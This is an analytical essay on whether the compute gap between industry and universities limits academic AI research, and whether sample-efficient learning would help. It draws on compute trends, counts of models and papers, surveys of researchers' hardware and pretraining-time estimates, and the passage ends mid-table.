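# Does the compute behind leading benchmark results limit academic AI research, and would sample-efficient learning help?

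## The argument, its premises and its terms

A benchmark is a fixed test, such as a set of exam questions or a video game, on which researchers score AI systems to compare methods. The best published score so far is the state-of-the-art result. For much of the past decade, developers have raised it partly by using more compute, the arithmetic operations used to train or run a system. Large companies can afford far more compute than universities can. Some researchers conclude that this compute divide is forcing academics out of AI research, and that sample-efficient methods, which learn from fewer examples, would let them take part again.

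In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. MineRL, a reinforcement-learning contest at the 2019 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, limited how much practice a program could have. Its organisers, Guss, Codel and colleagues (2021), argued in *NeurIPS 2019 Competition* that each advance in the celebrated game-playing systems of the late 2010s had taken exponentially more computing power. They granted that some of the increase came from heavier computation per sample (one step of experience in a simulated environment), but attributed most of it to the number of samples.

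They gave figures for how much play leading systems needed. Programs that matched human players at Atari games needed between 44 million and more than 200 million frames, or 200 to over 900 hours. AlphaStar needed 200 years of StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five needed more than 11,000 years of the team game Dota 2. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go against itself. As a result, they wrote, "a shrinking portion of the AI community has the resources" to improve such systems or reproduce their results. If the number of samples is what makes this research expensive, then methods that need fewer, for instance because they first learn from recordings of human players, should allow more people to do it.

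The sample counts are not enough to settle the diagnosis. Atari games, Go and Dota 2 differ enormously in difficulty, so a rise in samples from one to the next reflects harder problems as well as methods that need more samples. Guss and colleagues did not break down how much of the extra compute went on samples and how much on larger networks, or count the research groups that had dropped out. They also wanted sample efficiency because a self-driving car cannot practise on real roads for 200 years, a reason unrelated to university budgets. In the proposal for the next year's contest, Guss, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2021, in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*) repeat the case almost word for word, but change the "exponentially increasing" number of samples in the opening to an "ever-increasing" one. Several of the organisers worked at Microsoft Research, OpenAI or DeepMind, so the complaint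 did not come only from universities.

### "AI and Compute" and what has happened since

The MineRL organisers relied on a blog post, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), as evidence for the exponential growth in compute. It estimates how many operations it took to train well-known systems from 2012 onwards. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication. OpenAI found that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months and had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, would have given a sevenfold rise over the same period.

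That series begins with AlexNet, the image classifier that set the record for a University of Toronto team in 2012. It trained for five to six days on two graphics processing units (GPUs) made for playing video games, using about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. GPUs are chips that perform many operations in parallel, and they now do most of the world's AI training. A 300,000-fold increase over AlexNet's total gives roughly 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the total for AlphaGo Zero at the other end of the series.

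OpenAI chose systems that were well known, disclosed enough detail and used a lot of compute for their time. The trend therefore describes the systems that used the most compute, not typical research. The estimates aim to be right within a factor of two or three, a small error next to the 300,000-fold growth. OpenAI's explanation of that growth differs from the MineRL one. OpenAI attributed it mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. More chips can process more samples or train a bigger network on the same samples, and the post does not separate the two. OpenAI said only that "some types of AI research" were becoming expensive, so policymakers should consider giving academic AI research more money.

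*Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Since 2010, Epoch AI estimates, it has grown 4.4-fold a year, mostly because of higher spending. Both rates are well below the tenfold a year that OpenAI reported in 2018, but still very high. The largest training run for which Epoch AI has an estimate, that of xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a billion times as much as AlexNet.

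Falling chip prices make up only part of the difference. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. If both trends hold, the gap between the frontier and a university with a flat hardware budget grows about 3.4-fold each year.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the company's Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that pushed the frontier forward, according to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, but called compute an important foundation for AI research. The figure includes post-training, the later stages that adapt a model after its first and largest round of training, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*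 on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there pointed out that the very strongest Claude models may have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's summary that AI progress has come mainly from scale, and it weakens the idea that every new record requires the largest training run yet. But it offers universities little immediate help, because 10²⁶ FLOP is still 200 million times AlexNet's total, and the figure for training one model leaves out the trial runs a laboratory uses to find better algorithms.

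### Five premises

The argument starts from the growth in compute and concludes that sample-efficient learning would help academic research. It depends on five separate claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

1. Leading benchmark results take ever more compute. Estimates of training compute bear on this, together with records of what it costs to produce a score.
2. Universities lack that compute. Surveys of researchers' hardware can test this directly. Counts of who publishes large models test it indirectly: of the models released in 2025 that Epoch AI lists as notable, 87 came from industry alone and one from academia alone, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).
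3. The lack limits what academic research can find out, and not only who holds the record. The evidence here includes researchers' accounts of projects they gave up, and, on the other side, important findings from small budgets.
4. Learning from fewer samples costs less compute. Controlled experiments can test this if they cap the training data and also report the operations spent.
5. The savings help universities more than large laboratories. This is a question for economic reasoning and for the record of past efficiency gains, because a company can adopt a published method as easily as a university can.

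Much of the public argument treats two claims as one, that universities will rarely hold the record on benchmarks that require a lot of compute and that academic research has lost its value. Growing compute and universities' limited funds are enough to establish the first claim but not the second. A group that never tops a leaderboard may still explain why the leading method works, or show that the test measures the wrong thing. Records are also short-lived. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) observes that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction, meaning that the best systems all score close to the maximum.

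Sample-efficient learning could fail to help even if the argument is entirely right about the problem. Sample-efficient methods might use as much compute as the methods they replace, or they might reduce everyone's compute use by the same proportion and leave the gap unchanged. The first possibility is partly a matter of arithmetic.

### Why fewer samples need not mean less compute

A neural network is a long sequence of multiplications and additions, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that sequence. A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers adjust the parameters so that the model predicts the next token across a huge body of text. Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Stanford HAI. In post-training, developers train the model further with worked examples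 or reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says the reinforcement-learning stage teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Inference is running the finished model to get answers.

A simple rule gives the approximate compute of a training run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. To process a token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the error and takes about twice as much compute, or 4 FLOP. OpenAI used the same factors in 2018, counting two operations per multiply-add and multiplying by three to cover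 the forward and backward passes. The rule leaves out some smaller computations. For models that use only part of their network for each token, N should count only the active parameters.

For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens of text, the rule gives 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A GPU that sustains 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about a third of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip, would finish the training in a little over four days. The same GPU would need about 9,600 years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

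D counts every token the model processes, including repeats, so it equals the number of distinct tokens multiplied by the number of epochs, or full passes over the data. Sample efficiency concerns only how few distinct tokens a method needs to reach a given performance, while compute efficiency concerns the whole product. Suppose two methods each train a 100-million-parameter model and reach the same score.

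| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct tokens | 100 million | 20 million |
| Passes over the data | 1 | 20 |
| Tokens processed | 100 million | 400 million |
| Training compute | 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |

Method B needs a fifth of the data that method A needs, but four times the compute. B would suit a group with little text, say in a language with few speakers, but not a group with few GPUs. The two methods would use the same amount of compute if B made five passes over its data, and B would save compute only with fewer. If B also needed a larger model, it would have to make fewer than five passes just to match A.

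Two of OpenAI's worked examples from 2018 illustrate the same point. A ResNet image classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs, but went over them 128 times and so processed about 154 million images. DQN, an early Atari-playing program, made 5 million updates on batches of 32 stored examples, or 160 million examples. Although these totals are almost equal, the ResNet took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than four thousand times as much as DQN's 2.3 × 10¹⁵, which excludes the compute for running the game and choosing moves. Nearly all of the difference comes from the size of the networks. Each image took 11.4 billion multiply-adds in the ResNet, while each example took about 2.5 million in DQN. The ResNet used more compute even though it trained on fewer distinct samples.

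The MineRL argument is stronger when producing samples takes a lot of compute. In a simulated game, every new sample requires running the simulator and, usually, running the network to choose an action. Using fewer samples therefore saves compute, although a method can use up that saving by training longer on each one. Pretraining on web text is different because the text already exists, and processing it a second time takes as much compute as the first. Reinforcement learning in post-training resembles the game, since the model has to generate the answers it learns from. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, about 2 FLOP per parameter.

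Inference also takes compute, and training on less data does not directly reduce it. Developers can often raise a benchmark score by letting a finished model write out long reasoning before it answers. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, writing a hundred times as many tokens takes about a hundred times as much compute.

### Can research do without large compute?

In an exchange of posts in June 2026, the machine-learning researcher Mengdi Wang called research without compute impossible, and two other researchers in the field, Yi Ma and Pasquale Minervini, disagreed. The two sides differ on the third premise, that a lack of compute limits what academics can find out, since someone can reject Wang's conclusion and still accept that universities own far fewer GPUs than companies do.

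Li Guoqi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, shares Wang's worry. In 新浪网's *AI时代科研有多贵* (2026), a Chinese news item on the cost of research in the age of AI, Li called compute the biggest problem at present and said that rental prices for high-end computing had nearly doubled in a year. Li is well placed to know how tight the constraint feels, but a good deal of research could still be going on despite it.

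Taken literally, "impossible" is too strong. An appendix to *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, OpenAI's page for its 2018 analysis, lists influential results that needed little compute. Generative adversarial networks, a method for producing realistic images from the Université de Montréal in 2014, took less than 0.006 petaflop/s-days, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Variational autoencoders, from the University of Amsterdam, took less than a thousandth of that. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a twenty-thousandth of what the series implies for AlphaGo Zero that same year.

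The list is weaker evidence about 2026 than it looks. OpenAI picked successes, and the transformer came from Google. The older entries also date from a time when even the largest experiments used little compute. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used at most 0.1 petaflop/s-days, which the H100 in the earlier example could perform in about seven hours. A university group could invent a method on its own machines and then test it at close to the largest scale anyone was using. A group can still invent a method that way today, but to know whether it works at the largest scale, it needs either someone else's cluster or a reason to believe that a result from a small model will hold in a large one.

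How much this matters depends on the research question. Researchers may be able to show on one GPU that a new training algorithm improves results, but they cannot promise that the improvement holds at 10²⁶ FLOP without runs far too large for that GPU. Someone studying how a large model represents facts needs a large model, but does not need to train it if a company has released an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download. Proving why a method converges may not require a GPU.

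## Who publishes large models and leading results

Companies release nearly all of the AI models that set records, while universities write most of the papers. Several teams have counted the models or the papers, but their counts leave out projects that researchers dropped or never started.

### The 2025 count and its entry rules

Stanford HAI's figures for 2025 come from Epoch AI's dataset of notable models as of 12 February 2026. Of the 95 models for that year, 87 came from industry, one from academia, five from industry and academia together, and two from other organisations. OpenAI released 19 of the 95, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. In 2024, industry produced nearly 90% of notable models and academia none, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026).

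Universities appear slightly more often if joint work is counted. At least six of the 95 models had academic authors, and Stanford HAI credits Tsinghua University with four models and the University of Illinois with three in its tally by organisation.

Epoch AI marks a model as notable if it beat the best published result on a recognised benchmark, collected more than 5,000 citations, drew more than a million monthly users or was historically important. A model also qualifies if training it cost more than $1 million, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher. Staff can add other models at their discretion.

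The cost test favours organisations with money and the user test favours those with customers, so the list would include many company models even if universities set their share of records. Universities probably have their best chance of qualifying through citations. But a model released in 2025 had at most 13 months to collect 5,000 citations before Stanford HAI took its figures, while a model from 2015 has had a decade. Even the older threshold of 1,000, which Epoch AI still gives on its dataset page, is hard to reach that fast. Some of the recent fall in the academic count may therefore disappear as citations build up.

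The curators can also miss models. In April 2026, South Korea's science ministry announced that Stanford HAI would raise the country's 2025 count from five models to eight after the ministry asked for a recheck, according to Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026). Digital Today (2026) names the eight, all from companies. The correction slightly increases industry's lead, but the list had missed three of one country's eight models and may have missed university models too. Even with 20 more academic models on the list, industry would still have produced about three quarters of the total.

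### The largest models and the records

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, used an earlier version of the same dataset, with about 650 models, and changed the criteria for including models. They dropped models that had qualified only through wide use or a notable deployment, such as Stable Diffusion and AlphaFold2, because companies reach customers more easily. They also compared each model's citations with those of other papers from the same five years, because older papers have had more time to collect citations.

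Among the quarter of models that used the most compute for their time, academic laboratories produced around 65% in the early 2010s but only about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams from industry alone produced around 81%. The decline appears even under rules that are fairer to universities, so the curators' choices are unlikely to explain it.

Universities were least represented among developers of large language and image models. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, industry alone produced 16 and academia alone produced one. The largest model an academic team had led by then was ProtT5-XXL, a model of protein sequences. The team trained it on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, but used less than 1% of the compute that went into industry's largest model.

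Errors in the compute estimates matter little for this result, because sorting models into quarters needs only a rough figure for each. The result would probably hold even if public estimates are too high, as Kaplan says they typically have been for Claude models. A more serious limitation is that a list of the models with the most compute naturally favours whoever has the most compute, so we cannot infer from it who gets the best scores.

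Industry's share of leading benchmark results also grew. On 20 benchmarks, in areas from image recognition and translation to robotics, industry, alone or with university partners, had the leading model 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020 to about 2022. In sentiment analysis, where a program judges the emotional tone of a text, academic teams without industry partners led 77% of the time until 2017 and never after 2020.

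### What changed after 2012

Companies might have taken a larger share of AI research for reasons unrelated to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) tried to isolate deep learning's effect. They took 2012 as the turning point because AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest that year, which surprised most of the field and made GPUs the standard tool.

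"The De-democratization of AI" draws on 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer-science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten were AI conferences. The other 47 could serve as a comparison because they covered subjects, such as algorithms and mobile computing, that deep learning had affected much less.

For each AI conference, Ahmed and Wahed predicted how many papers a group of institutions would have published if deep learning had not taken off. The prediction combines the conference's usual level, its size that year and trends among the 47 other conferences, weighted by how closely the AI conference had followed those trends before 2012. Statisticians call this a generalised synthetic control. The estimated effect is

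effect = papers published − papers predicted

averaged over the AI conferences and the years from 2012 on. Ahmed and Wahed calculated it in two ways. In their main count, a paper with authors from Google and MIT adds one to the total for technology firms and one to the total for top universities. In the other count, each paper is worth one point, which its authors share.

| Group | Effect per conference per year, full credit to every group | Effect per conference per year, authors share one point |
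|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | +44 | +22 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 | +18 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | no clear change | −6 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | no clear change | −6 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 | −12 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 | −7 |

The gains are large relative to the technology firms' average of 23 papers per conference per year over the whole dataset. A minus sign means fewer papers than predicted, not necessarily fewer than before. The shortfall for universities ranked 201–300 is the best-supported negative result because it appears in both counts. It also appears, at about 15 papers, when Ahmed and Wahed use a different university ranking, although they give this figure as eight at one point in the text. The shortfall for universities ranked 301–500 is no longer statistically significant under that ranking.

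When each paper is worth one point, split among its authors, the points at a conference add up to its number of papers. For a conference of a given size, any gain by firms and top universities must therefore lower some other group's total. The estimates are informative about which groups lost.

Most of the firms' gain came through partnerships. Joint papers by firms and universities rose by about 41 per conference per year, compared with eight for papers by firms alone. Firms wrote 26 of the extra joint papers with universities in the top 50, and only four with those ranked 301–500. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also finds that joint papers have become more common at leading AI conferences since 2017 and 2018. The compute divide therefore exists among universities too. Students at top universities may be able to publish using a company's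 hardware, but those at middle-ranked universities usually have no such partner.

To check for false alarms, Ahmed and Wahed repeated the analysis as if the turning point had come in 2009, and then as if deep learning had transformed software-engineering conferences. Neither version showed an effect, which makes it less likely that the method detects breaks where none exist.

The design shows when the change happened more clearly than why. Deep learning increased the value of compute, but also of large private datasets and of people who knew how to train neural networks. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020, and a department that loses its researchers will publish less regardless of its hardware. To connect the change to compute, Ahmed and Wahed compared the words in different groups' papers and found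 that large technology firms published more on deep learning than universities did. That would also be true if data or talent had been the main constraint. They also took their list of firms and their university rankings from 2018, near the end of the period, so some firms may be on the list because AI had already made them bigger.

### Who writes the papers

Universities still account for most of the research literature as a whole. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied papers about foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many tasks. They used keywords to identify 5,889 such papers among the 34,828 accepted at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 2% in 2022 to 35% in 2024.

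They assigned each paper to the sector of its senior author, and counted 4,851 from academia, 1,425 from industry and 239 from elsewhere. These add up to 6,515, so they seem to include about 630 submissions that were rejected by or withdrawn from ICLR, one of the conferences. Even if all of those were academic, universities would still have led about 72% of the accepted papers. Google and Microsoft published more than any other institution, but the academic papers came from 611 institutions and the industry papers from 163.

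Broader counts show a similar pattern. Stanford HAI found that academia produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 and industry 11.5%, excluding papers with unknown affiliations. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) cites an earlier study, Färber and Tampakis (2024), which counted 72,000 purely academic AI papers, 3,800 joint ones and 1,500 from companies alone.

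These totals include many papers that few people read, but academia also leads among the most cited. Stanford HAI found that industry produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2022 and six of the 100 for 2024. Industry's influence has not fallen that far, because joint papers are counted separately. Google researchers alone contributed to seven of the 100 for 2024, so at least one of those papers must have been joint. The 2024 ranking will also change as newer papers collect citations. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity* cites another analysis of AI conference papers, in which industrial teams were more likely to write highly cited work.

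### Why both sets of counts can be right

Epoch AI lists about a hundred notable models for each recent year, while Stanford HAI counted roughly 258,000 AI publications in 2024. Even if companies produced all of the notable models, that would barely affect the publication count. Most papers do not introduce a large new model. Among the foundation-model papers that Hao and colleagues collected, only 13.3% were mainly about pretraining, while about 36% were about adapting models after pretraining and 49% were about using finished ones. Models from LLaMA, Meta's open-weight family, appeared most often.

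Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, and the median project in the team's survey took 123 days. Four H100s running for that long at the speed assumed earlier would perform about 1.4 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/36,000 of the estimate for Grok 4. A researcher with that equipment could publish at a leading conference every year without training a model that competes for a record.

The counts also differ in how they treat joint work. Suppose a professor supervises a paper with two co-authors from Google. Hao and colleagues would normally count it as academic, because the professor is the senior author. It would count as industry work in the tally of benchmark records, as a collaboration in Stanford HAI's model count, and in full for both sides in Ahmed and Wahed's main count. These choices affect the totals more as joint papers become more common.

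Academics could still publish most machine learning papers while withdrawing from some subjects. To look for signs of this, Besiroglu and colleagues counted words associated with large-scale computing in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers, published between 2012 and 2021 in the 25 largest sub-fields of machine learning. A 10% rise in such words was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers from academic-only teams. In language modelling, the fall was 2.76%.

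Word counts are a crude substitute for compute. Besiroglu and colleagues built the list from abstracts describing models trained with at least 10¹⁹ FLOP, selecting words that seemed related to large-scale computing. It includes "GPU" and "large-scale", but also "memory", "size" and "days", and the names of company systems such as Megatron and GShard, so it may partly measure how companies write. The team reports that reasonable changes to the list do not change the overall pattern. Even so, an academic-only share also falls when professors keep working on the same subject but add an industry co-author.

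Some academics have responded to the cost of large models by studying those that companies release. Google published the language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers about it more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or around 3% of the conference. This research depends on what companies choose to share. Stanford HAI found that 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were available only through an API, which lets users send requests to a model on the developer's servers, and that 80 came without their training code. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models and estimated that an all-industry team was about 32 percentage points less likely to publish its code than an all-academic one.

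Academics could write most accepted papers and still be quite frustrated, since they may have settled for questions that need less compute than the ones they wanted to ask. Surveys of what limits researchers are better evidence of that frustration. Reviewers may also make allowances for limited compute. COLM, one of the eight conferences, asks them to bear in mind that most researchers have no access to large-scale compute.

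### What papers leave out about their hardware

Estimates of the hardware gap between ordinary academic and industrial papers vary widely. Besiroglu and colleagues compared the hardware used in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021 and found that teams with an industry author had, on average, five times the peak speed. Around 30% of industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team. However, a few very large clusters can raise an average substantially, and peak speed does not measure how long the machines ran. The researchers also tried to estimate training compute for a random sample of 519 papers, but could do so for only 109 models.

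Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, found a smaller gap. They searched 13,921 papers from three leading language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025 for the type and number of GPUs used. After adjusting for year, conference and subject, papers with an industry author reported about 85% more computing capability than others. They used logarithms, which reduces the influence of a few very large clusters. Hao and colleagues found no significant difference between industry and academia, perhaps partly because their method classifies as academic many joint papers that used company hardware.

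These comparisons all depend on what authors disclose. In Hao and colleagues' data, only 16.51% of papers gave a number of GPUs. That figure understates disclosure because GPT-4o mini, the language model the team used to extract the numbers, missed many of them. When two researchers checked 312 papers by hand, they found a GPU count in 172, while the model found one in only 116. Chen and colleagues used a newer model and found both the type and the number of GPUs in 38.5% of the papers they studied. That share rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025.

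Missing data would distort the comparison if companies and universities disclosed their hardware at different rates. Chen and colleagues tested for this and found that having an industry author changed the chance of full disclosure by about one percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero. But they excluded 167 papers that used TPUs, Google's own AI chips, from the test. Since their capability measure covers only GPUs, it may miss some of the largest industrial set-ups.

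Authors who disclose how many GPUs they used often give a number that differs from the actual one. Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 first authors, who had written the 312 papers in the hand check. For 140 papers, they could compare the published number of GPUs with the author's account. The author had used more GPUs than reported in 65 cases (46%), fewer in 21 (15%), and the same number in 54 (39%). Some authors said they had run experiments that were not included in the paper. Others had used several clusters and reported only the one that ran most of the experiments.

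The median of four GPUs is therefore probably lower than what a whole project needs. The survey cannot show whether companies understate their hardware more than universities do, because the team recruited through university email lists and social media, and 267 first authors were from academia but only 36 from industry.

### Compute and citations

Compute is only weakly linked to a paper's influence. Hao and colleagues found a modest correlation between the number of GPUs a paper used and its citations, and a stronger one between computing speed and citations. They also compared accepted and rejected papers at ICLR, the only one of their eight conferences that publishes its rejected submissions. Rejected papers had used somewhat fewer GPUs on average, but the two distributions were very similar.

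Chen and colleagues measured the link between GPU capability and citations more closely, using papers from 2020 to 2023 because these had had time to collect citations. Each year, the 20% of papers with the most GPU capability held between 84% and 90% of the total capability and received 27% to 32% of the citations. Their share of citations was higher than the 20% or so expected if hardware and citations were unrelated, but far lower than their share of GPU capability. About 14.5% of them were among the most-cited tenth of papers, compared with 9.1% of the rest.

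After adjusting for subject, conference and team size, Chen and colleagues found that ten times the GPU capability was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation ranking. Their statistical model explained less than half a percentage point more of the variation between papers when it included GPU capability. With another standard way of ranking citations, the rise was 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

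Even the 3.5 points may overstate the hardware's effect. Famous groups attract both money and readers, so their papers might do well even with fewer GPUs. In a slightly smaller set of papers, the estimate fell from 3.1 points to 2.7 when Chen and colleagues also adjusted for authors' past citations and the standing of their institutions. Other differences between groups, such as the quality of their ideas, are harder to measure.

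The analysis may understate how much research depends on compute because it excludes papers that don't report GPUs. A group that runs all its experiments through a company's API has no GPUs to report, yet its results may depend on a model that only a handful of companies could have trained.

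## What researchers report about compute, and what university hardware can do

In 2022, a team at Georgetown University asked several hundred AI researchers in the United States what held their work back. More blamed a shortage of skilled people or data than a shortage of compute, and academics and people in industry gave similar answers. These answers are good evidence that compute is not the main limit on academic research. But the survey predates ChatGPT, and the researchers who used the most compute were more worried about compute than the rest.

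### The Georgetown survey

Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, drew their sample from two lists. The first contained 27,172 people who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021 while working at a US institution. For the second, they searched LinkedIn for people in AI engineering jobs or in technical jobs at 46 AI start-ups. They picked about 5,000 profiles at random and found email addresses for 3,894.

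The team ran pilots in late spring 2022, sent out the main survey in June and followed up in July. They received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Of those who finished, 274 worked in academia, 120 in industry and 14 in government. If the team wrote to everyone on both lists, fewer than 2% replied, and those who replied may have cared either more or less about compute than those who did not.

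When respondents considered the project from the past five years that had contributed most to their field, 90% rated skill or specialised knowledge as very or extremely important to its success, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute and 51% of unique data. The 90% is hard to interpret because few researchers would deny that their best work took skill. Asked to choose what they would do first if the budget for their current project doubled, 52% chose hiring researchers or programmers, about a fifth chose buying compute, and a similar share chose collecting or cleaning data.

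Even the answers to that question may understate the need for compute. A doubled budget could help a group that needs twice as many GPUs, but a group that needs a hundred times as many would gain little from buying more and would sensibly hire someone instead.

Gelles and colleagues also asked how often respondents had rejected, revised or abandoned projects in the previous two years. Respondents had done all three more often for lack of data than for lack of compute, and had rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of available researchers than for lack of compute. Still, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked compute, and only 43% had never rejected one for that reason.

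The comparison between academia and industry also has a weakness. For their most compute-intensive project, academics reported spending much less money than industry researchers but using a similar number of GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour on one GPU, whatever its speed. An RTX 3090, a gaming card that many universities own, is rated at about 70 trillion operations a second, while an A100, made for data centres, is rated at about 310 trillion. Two researchers could therefore report the same number of GPU-hours when one had more than four times the compute. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they trust the spending figures even less, because most academics use machines that their university has already paid for and may record the cost as zero.

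Academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it, but they were not significantly more worried that a lack of compute would limit their contributions over the next decade. *The Main Resource is the Human*, a survey report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), adds that most academics did not name compute as a major reason they might leave for industry.

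Heavy users of compute were the main exception. People who had used more GPU-hours worried more about future access and had more often changed their plans for lack of compute. Academics who had used the most were the most worried. Gelles and colleagues suggest that people who want to do compute-intensive work choose subjects that require it, and then notice the shortage. They conclude that the problem affects a small minority, mostly people working on large foundation models.

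That minority has probably grown since the survey's fieldwork ended, four months before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Papers about foundation models have since become far more common, although most of them do not require a large cluster. The survey therefore does not measure how today's researchers would rank compute against people and data.

### What a university researcher can use

In a smaller survey from April 2024, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (*$100K or 100 Days*, 2024) asked 50 academics at 35 institutions which GPUs they could use, how many at once and for how long. About 60% were PhD students. The team recruited respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, which probably attracted people with strong opinions about GPUs.

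The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped researchers could use four for weeks, or eight to 16 for days. Khandelwal and colleagues summarise academic hardware as one to eight GPUs for days or, at the higher end, weeks. Only 10% of respondents had access to H100s, then the newest data-centre chip.

Few respondents could rent more compute from a cloud company, since 85% had no cloud budget. Price is one reason. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that owning a machine with eight A100s costs less than $200,000, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years costs about $650,000.

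Sixty-six percent of respondents rated their access to GPUs three or lower out of five. A three meant "I can run many but not all experiments that I wish to", so the 66% includes people with fairly mild complaints as well as those who could run almost nothing. Some described waiting two or three days for a GPU, and longer before conference deadlines. For 41%, the university's cluster could not spread one job across several machines, which limits the size of model they can train.

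Access to hardware also varied a lot between institutions. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer and no cluster. A respondent in Switzerland expected the country's universities to share 10,000 H100s soon.

Between 70% and 80% of respondents used their GPUs for tasks such as adapting models, running them or training small ones, and 57% for analysing models. Only 17% pretrained models, all with fewer than a billion parameters. These answers are consistent with the Georgetown survey, since a researcher can have too few GPUs and still need staff more. Khandelwal and colleagues asked whether respondents had enough GPUs, while Gelles and colleagues asked whether GPUs mattered more than people or data.

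### How long pretraining takes on four or eight GPUs

Khandelwal and colleagues suspected that some academics avoid pretraining because they don't know how long it would take, so the team timed several well-known models on the kinds of GPU that universities have. Most of the language models came from Pythia, a family with a fully published training recipe. Each Pythia model trains on about 300 billion tokens.

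The team estimated training time by timing a few steps on random data and multiplying the time per step by the number of steps in the original recipe, without training any model to the end. They tested nearly 3,000 combinations of model, hardware and settings this way, using about 2,000 GPU-hours.

Much of the difficulty comes from limited GPU memory. During training, the GPU must store the model's parameters, the corrections to them and many intermediate results. If these do not fit, training cannot start. If they barely fit, the GPU can process only a few examples at a time, leaving some of its processing capacity unused. The team tested two groups of remedies, excluding any that would change what the model learns.

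The first group makes training faster at no cost to the user:

- Compiling translates the model's general-purpose code into instructions for a particular GPU.
- Custom kernels are hand-written GPU programs for particular parts of a network. FlashAttention, for example, speeds up the part of a transformer that relates each token to the others.
- A lower-precision mode drops the last few digits of numbers inside multiplications, which makes them faster.

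The second group saves memory, normally at some cost in speed:

- Activation checkpointing keeps only some of the intermediate results and calculates the others again when the backward pass needs them.
- Sharding divides the parameters and related data among the GPUs, so that each stores only a part. The GPUs then spend time sending the parts to one another.
- Offloading moves some of the data to the computer's ordinary memory, which is larger but much slower to reach.

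The memory-saving methods sometimes cut training time, by up to 71%. They freed enough memory for the GPU to process more examples at once, which more than made up for the delays they caused. The best combination of methods is hard to guess, though. On average it was 2.3 times as fast as the median combination, which was slower than using no memory-saving method at all.

Training Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model, originally took 64 GPUs three days, or 192 GPU-days. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four A100s would need 41 days with ordinary settings and 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, with the best settings. The model still processes the same 300 billion tokens and needs about the same number of operations, so the saving comes from keeping the GPUs busy rather than from sample efficiency.

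The table gives the estimated days of training with the best settings.

| Model | Parameters | 4 A100s | 8 A100s | 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 3 | 2 | 1 |
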